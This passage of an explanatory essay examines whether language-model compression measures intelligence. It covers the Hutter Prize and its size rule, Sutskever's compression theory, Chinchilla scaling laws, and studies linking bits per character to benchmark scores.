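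The results on images and sound were more surprising. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 70B a raw compression rate of 43.4% on the image patches, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and 16.4% on speech, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The paper's results table lists 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, still better than both formats. PNG was easy to beat on these images, since the general-purpose compressor LZMA2 reached 57.9%.

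Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to in-context learning, in which the model adjusts its predictions to the earlier bytes in the chunk without changing its weights. Compression did improve as the models got further into a chunk. Small Transformers trained only on enwik8 could not adapt in this way. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed enwik9 to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images.

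Chinchilla's training data consisted of web pages, books and code. The researchers think it possible but unlikely that some of the web pages contained images or sound written out as text. Even if they did, such files are usually in compressed formats like JPEG, whose bytes look nothing like rows of raw pixels, so I doubt they would have helped much. Contamination is a bigger worry for the result on text, because the training data included Wikipedia and the 8.3% may partly reflect memorized articles.

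The adjusted compression rate adds the size of the model to the size of the compressed data. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at two bytes each, and enwik9 is 1 GB, so Chinchilla's adjusted rate on it is 14,008.3%. For the small Transformer, the adjustment raises the rate only from 17.0% to 17.7%.

A larger data set would spread the model's size over more text. If the compression rates stayed the same, Chinchilla would overtake LZMA2 after about 950 GB of text and fx2-cmix after about 5 TB. Delétang and colleagues also found, using small Transformers, that for a data set of a given size, larger models improved the adjusted rate only until the extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

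Smaller pretrained models do much better on the adjusted measure, but still worse than fx2-cmix. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million parameters and compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes. According to a comment in the Hacker News discussion *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip (2024)*, the program and its model are a 159 MB download, while nncp takes up 1.2 MB. Tsai (2026) reports an adjusted rate of about 18% on enwik9 without further training, compared with 11.1% for fx2-cmix. Tsai describes the result as a new state of the art, which may be true among pretrained language models but not overall.

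| Compressor | Compressed enwik9 | With program and weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB | 322.6 MB |
| fx2-cmix | 110.1 MB | 110.8 MB |
| nncp | 106.6 MB | 107.3 MB |
| tufazip | about 101 MB | 105.4 MB |
| ts_zip | 135.4 MB | about 295 MB |
| Chinchilla 70B | about 83 MB | about 140,000 MB |

Language models are still impractical for everyday compression. Tufazip needs two of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for about a week to compress the file and about as long to restore it, and it saves only 5.4 MB over fx2-cmix. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models leave out running times, and they propose a cost model that weighs the price of computing against the price of storage. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama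 model on text in eight widely spoken languages, and they consider language models highly impractical for compression.

### The case against counting size

The writer Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the size rule is elegant but now excludes the kind of AI that works. Modern models improve by becoming larger and training on more data, while the prize uses a 1 GB file and a processor without a GPU. Gwern writes that GPT-5 would be "stupider than a cat" by the prize's measure. If one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text, the extra terabyte adds 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model must compress 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 800 TB, to make up for its size.

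Gwern also thinks the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a language-model contest that also scored entries by compression, in bits per byte, but the similarity doesn't show that the prize inspired the contest.

Hutter answers the complaint about large networks with online learning. He points out that the code for an untrained network is short, however many weights it has. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 that this method gives much shorter total descriptions of data than sending the trained weights. Nncp and tufazip use it successfully on enwik9. But it answers only part of Gwern's objection, because an untrained network that reads 1 GB will not learn what a model learns from many terabytes. Delétang and colleagues chose not to use online coding because training their models during both encoding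 and decoding would have taken too much computation.

Gwern would stop counting the model's size against its score and would prevent memorisation by testing on text not yet written. Entrants would submit a finished model, and the organisers would later measure how well it predicted the next month's or year's edits to Wikipedia, within a fixed limit on computation. Every entrant would also see the current champion's predictions and score only for the bits saved beyond them. This would reward new ideas over repeated training, but a score relative to the current champion could not be an absolute measure of intelligence.

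Hutter distrusts separate test sets because they can leak, contestants can tune their programs to them, and they may repeat what is in the training data. Testing on future text makes leaks much less likely, but some repetition would remain, since Wikipedia editors often copy or paraphrase older text.

I think Gwern is right that size need not count when the test text is new. A model cannot have memorised a passage written after it was trained, except where the passage repeats something older. When the test file is public and 20 years old, as enwik9 is, some penalty for size is essential. The Hutter Prize and a test on new text also measure different abilities, so a model could be excellent at predicting new text and still do poorly on the prize. The prize measures how much a program can learn from one gigabyte and a small amount of built-in knowledge, whereas a test on new text measures how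 well a model predicts after all its training.

### Tuning to one file

Entrants know exactly which file they have to compress, and the rules allow a program that works only on that file. To choose the order in which fx2-cmix compresses the Wikipedia articles, Orav and Knoll used an outside AI model to turn each one into 1,024 numbers representing its content. They reduced these to one number per article, sorted by it so that similar articles were close together, and then made some adjustments by hand. The outside model's size doesn't count towards the total, but any information about the order that the program needs does.

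In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries overfit enwik9. He says we don't know whether the winners learn syntax, meaning or just formatting, and Hutter estimates that about a quarter of the file is tables, links, XML and the like. Fraser adds that a deep grasp of meaning makes a program larger and saves too few bits to offset the added size. If so, counting the program's size discourages the kind of understanding the prize is meant to promote, at least when the file is only 1 GB.

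The rule limits overfitting in the strict sense. If an entrant tries 1,000 settings and keeps the best, recording the choice takes about 10 bits, and luck alone is unlikely to save many more than that. The fx2-cmix compressor is 441,463 bytes, or 0.4% of the total, so it has little room for memorised text. But the rule does not prevent specialisation. Wikipedia's markup has real patterns, and a program can save many bits by exploiting them without getting any better at compressing other text.

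Hutter replies that large gains will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and that such programs will also compress other text well. The online learning compressors fit this description better than fx2-cmix, whose treatment of links and templates is hand-made. Testing compressors on a wider range of data would show directly whether they work well on other data too. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) presents a benchmark for general-purpose compressors, which may use no more than 8 GB of memory.

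## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

The Hutter Prize is based on the idea that better compression leads to more capable programs, but entrants don't have to show that their programs can do anything besides compress. In August 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, on why compressing raw data should help a system with other tasks.

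### Sutskever's theory

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat" on a photograph. Sutskever pointed out that this kind of learning has a mathematical guarantee. If a model does well on more training examples than it has degrees of freedom, and new examples come from the same source, it will almost certainly do well on those too. Learning from unlabelled data has no such guarantee, because training reduces the loss on raw data, while developers care about something else, such as correct answers.

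Sutskever's solution uses two files: X, a large amount of unlabelled data, and Y, the data for some task. If we join the files and compress them together, a good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y. Suppose that X compresses to 1,000 MB alone, Y to 10 MB alone, and the two together to 1,006 MB. The 4 MB saved measures the structure they share. For example, X might be ordinary English, and Y might be English with its letters swapped according to a secret key. No message appears in both forms, but a good compressor would still find the key, because "English with these letters swapped" is a much shorter description of Y than one that doesn't use X.

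The ideal is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X. Neural networks cannot take a huge data set as an input, but Sutskever argued that compressing both files together is just as good. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, gives the result behind this:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log K(X,Y))

The last term is tiny. In the example, the logarithm of the joint length in bits is about 33, while K(Y|X) is about 6 MB. Joint compression only requires adding Y to the training data.

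Sutskever used "regret" to mean the help that a learner fails to get from X. An algorithm has low regret if no other algorithm could have used X to predict Y much better. The shortest program has low regret compared with any compressor, because it is never longer than that compressor's output plus the compressor's own code. Low regret doesn't mean that X was useful, because X could be pure noise that wouldn't help any algorithm predict Y.

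Nobody can compute the shortest program, so a real system needs a substitute. Sutskever proposed gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce the loss. He described a network as a small computer, its weights as a program, and training as a search over the programs that fit within the computer's memory and number of steps. A larger network can run more programs, so it should come closer to the ideal.

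The weakest step in the theory is the claim that gradient descent finds a program nearly as short as the shortest one. The exact results are about the shortest program and don't show this. The blog post concedes that the main evidence for it is that trained networks generalise well. It adds that the theory ignores how long a program takes to run.

Sutskever accepted that language models are a poor test of the theory, because one can explain their behaviour without mentioning compression. He instead cited image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that treats an image as a sequence of pixels and predicts the next pixel. To see what the model had learned, the researchers trained a linear classifier to name the object in a picture from the model's internal values. The classifier was more accurate when the model predicted pixels better. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, its accuracy was close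 to but below that of the best unsupervised methods of the time.

The theory gives a reason for the network to contain information about the objects, but it does not explain why a linear classifier is enough to read that information out. Sutskever said only that the reason must be deep and that researchers might be able to state it clearly one day.

By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company and sounded less satisfied with pre-training. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He said evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, but probably not for mathematics or programming, so people may have a better way of learning. He also doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

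These remarks are compatible with the theory. In the theory's terms, today's networks have high regret, because they learn much less from their data than they could. But the remarks count against the practical conclusion many people drew from the talk, that larger networks and more data would be enough.

### Loss as code length

Researchers can predict how scale affects loss much more precisely than how it affects abilities. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the final losses of their models:

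L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model, which they said should correspond to the entropy of natural text. If we read the loss as a code length, E is the part no model can eliminate, A/N^α is the excess from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the excess from limited training data.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results on C4, a collection of web text, and found that E is 1.87 nats per token, A is about 521, B is about 1,488 and both exponents are 0.353. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two excess terms are about 0.08 nats each, so the predicted loss is about 2.0 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to about 2.89 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per character at four characters per token. Nearly all of this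 loss is E, the supposedly irreducible part. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger, which takes about 100 times the computing power, would lower the predicted loss by only 0.12 bits per token.

Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting a 2020 recommendation by researchers at OpenAI to train larger models for fewer steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes that recommendation partly to extrapolation from training runs that had not converged. The 2022 results showed that most large models of the time had been trained on too little text. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are equal, the best ratio does not change as computing power grows, so one ratio can serve for models of very different sizes. The original estimates were 0.34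 for α and 0.28 for β, according to *Predict before you train* (2026). However, the rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts loss less accurately as the gap in computing power grows between the training runs used to fit it and the runs it has to predict. It is also doubtful that E is the entropy of text. The true entropy of a text cannot depend on the kind of model used, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher E when it fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

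The formula can predict a saving of 0.12 bits per token, but it doesn't include performance on any task, so it can't predict whether the saving will come from better spelling, more facts or better reasoning. Researchers have to test the models to find out whether lower loss makes them more capable.

### Tests across many models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, ran the first broad test. They took 31 public models, including 19 general-purpose ones from nine model families, and compared each model's average score on benchmarks with how well it compressed text, using 12 benchmarks in three areas. For each area they collected at least about 100 million characters of matching text, as recent as they could get, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They measured compression in bits per character, because models divide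 text into tokens differently, and gave every model 1,900 tokens of context.

| Benchmarks | Text compressed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
| Coding | Code from GitHub | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Code from GitHub | −0.826 |
| Mathematics | Web pages | −0.623 |

The correlations are negative because fewer bits per character means better compression. In the first three rows they are remarkably strong for benchmark data, where rewording a prompt can move a score by several points. The text also has to match the task. In the last two rows, compression of web pages accounts for only about 39% of the variation in mathematics scores (0.623 squared), against 91% for compression of mathematics papers. So the results support a link between compressing a kind of text and doing well at related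 tasks, which is narrower than a link between compression and intelligence in general.

The mathematics result leaves out three Qwen models, which scored above the line. These models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions, a sign that the questions were in their training data. Leaving them out was reasonable. Compression has an advantage as a measure here because researchers can easily replace the test text with something newer.

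In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models on the three Python benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used, and found no clear relation between compression and benchmark scores. They then built a broader test with several programming languages and four kinds of task: writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. Some models were failing because of the format of their answers. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark, and a short round of extra training on 4,995 examples reduced this to one.

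With these changes, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a stretch of this curve short enough to look straight. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, though the two are comparable only if they are in the same units.

The relationship between compression and capability should be curved. If a task has only one correct answer, and the model encodes it in c bits, the model will produce it with probability 2^−c. Shortening the code from 10 bits to 9 raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, while shortening it from 2 bits to 1 raises it from 25% to 50%. This is only a rough approximation, because real programming tasks have many correct solutions, but it agrees with the finding that the same saving in bits improves performance more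 for a model that already compresses well.

Individual tasks fitted the curve less well than the combined score, and SQL fitted it less well than Python. On one multilingual benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters clearly beat one from the same family with 8 billion because it was better at C and C++.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not cover the reasoning models that lead in 2026. Repeating the studies would be difficult because the test requires a model's probability for every token of a given text, and companies with closed models generally do not provide those probabilities.

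### What else could explain the correlation

Larger models trained on more and better data tend both to compress better and to score higher, so compression and scores could correlate strongly even if compression did nothing for the scores. Sutskever's theory predicts the same pattern, because it holds that size and data improve abilities by improving compression. A sharper test would compare models of different sizes that have the same loss on the same text, to see whether the larger ones still score higher. The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests, since models from one family share much of their design and training data. In Conklin and colleagues' study of 47 open-weight models, how much a model's representations contained about the following text did not, by itself, correlate with benchmark scores.

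Another problem is that loss, like any lossless compression score, gives a bit saved on spelling the same weight as a bit saved on a proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* quotes Sutskever's best-known example, that a model able to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have worked out who did it. With eight equally likely suspects, solving the case saves three bits. At 0.72 bits per character, a novel of 600,000 characters takes about 432,000 bits. Good prediction does require solving the mystery, but someone looking only at the loss would hardly notice whether the model had solved it.

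Once a model has saved all the bits it can on easy things such as spelling, it can lower its loss further only by learning something harder. This is a good argument for expecting abilities to grow as the loss falls, but it does not show which ones will, because a model can also save bits by memorising obscure names and dates.

### Training after pre-training

Developers now train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good solutions. This can make a model better at reasoning but worse at compressing ordinary text. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer a question online give the same wrong answer, and the rest answer correctly. The best compressor gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and uses 0.97 bits per answer on average. A model trained to be correct might give the right answer a probability of 0.99. It would then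 use about 4 bits per answer on the same text, because it gives the more common wrong answer a probability of only 0.01.

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no such training, because they do not consider fine-tuned models general-purpose compressors. They also cited a common belief that models acquire their intelligence in pre-training and that this intelligence changes little afterwards. That belief is harder to defend now. In 2025, Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people were saying on Twitter, companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

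The best reply is that later training depends on what the model learned in pre-training. A model can only be rewarded for a good solution if it sometimes produces one, and a model that had learned nothing from text would almost never do so. Sutskever described the pre-training data as containing "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Huang and colleagues also cite early evidence, limited to LLaMA models, that a base model's compression predicts its mathematical ability after fine-tuning. If this holds more widely, low loss would still indicate a model's potential, but two models built on the same base model could differ greatly in ability.

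Reinforcement learning does improve compression of correct solutions rather than ordinary text, because raising a solution's probability lets it be encoded in fewer bits. But defending the claim that better compression means a more capable model in this way makes the claim almost trivial, since a model that gives correct solutions a high probability will produce them often.

### What loss leaves out

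Marc Finzi and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that loss measures only what a model still cannot predict, not how much it had to learn to get there. They start from the total code length that Hutter uses, the size of the model plus the size of the data encoded with it, but require the model to be a program that runs within a time limit. The program with the smallest total splits the information in the data into two parts. The average length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to any observer with that much computing power. The length of the program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that such an observer can learn.

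The area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss drops at once and then stays flat, the model had little to learn, whereas it has learned much more if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

To test whether this matters, they trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which follows easily from them. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves leading to it. The second format was harder to predict, so it compressed less well, but it had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

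The result shows that one cannot compare models by their losses on different data. It does not directly contradict Huang and colleagues, who compared all their models on the same text. The result may also explain why pre-training on text has produced broader abilities than pre-training on images. In one set of small images, over 99% of the information was random to the models tested, and most of that random information was the exact values of pixels.

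Another of their experiments supports Sutskever. They generated sequences from tables of probabilities and showed a model each table with some entries missing. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, which the program that generated the data never had to do because it had the full tables. Predicting text can likewise require abilities that producing it did not, since a novelist can choose the murderer before writing the first page, while the reader has to work out who it is.

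François Chollet, a researcher known for his ARC reasoning puzzles, makes a different objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not the skills it already has. By this definition, a model that needs ten million words to reach a certain loss is far more intelligent than one that needs ten trillion to reach the same loss. Sutskever's complaint about how models generalise is similar.

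The objection holds against the loss of a finished model but not against compression in general, because an online learning compressor such as nncp produces a shorter total code when it learns faster. Chollet favours systems that search for a short program to solve each new task. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* replies that this suits puzzles with simple rules, but that nobody knows how to do it for tasks that need a lot of prior knowledge.

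### Statistical and algorithmic compression

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do the wrong kind of compression because they exploit statistical patterns, whereas scientific understanding requires finding the process that generated the data, such as a short program that computes the digits of pi. Their test gives a model short binary sequences and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct, compact formula can earn full marks. Listing the positions of the 1s earns at most a tenth of full marks, and copying out the sequence earns at most a hundredth.

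The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1 by listing positions every time. The newest models tested, which were from late 2025 and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero because all their answers were wrong. The researchers' own method scores 1 by design. Models did better on sequences of ordinary integers, which the researchers attributed to memorisation.

These scores are weak evidence about ability. Several older models scored about 0.008 by copying every sequence, which newer models could surely do as well. The newer models may therefore have scored zero because they attempted real formulas and failed, not because they were less capable. For short strings, the shortest program also depends heavily on the programming language. In Python, the shortest program for a dozen irregular bits may well be one that prints them, which is the answer the test penalises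 most.

The line between the two kinds of compression is also less sharp than the argument requires. A model can give a high probability to the digits after "37 × 48 =" only if it has memorised the answer or learned to multiply. Text contains far too many calculations to memorise, so a model that predicts them well must have learned something like an algorithm.

Hector Zenil, who led the SuperARC team, has moved some way towards this view. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he said that the deep-learning school was "more right than I believed at the beginning", and that language models compress a model of the world. He credits recent mathematical proofs by AI to systems that combine language models with symbolic tools. If he is right, a language model's loss on text measures only one component of such a system.
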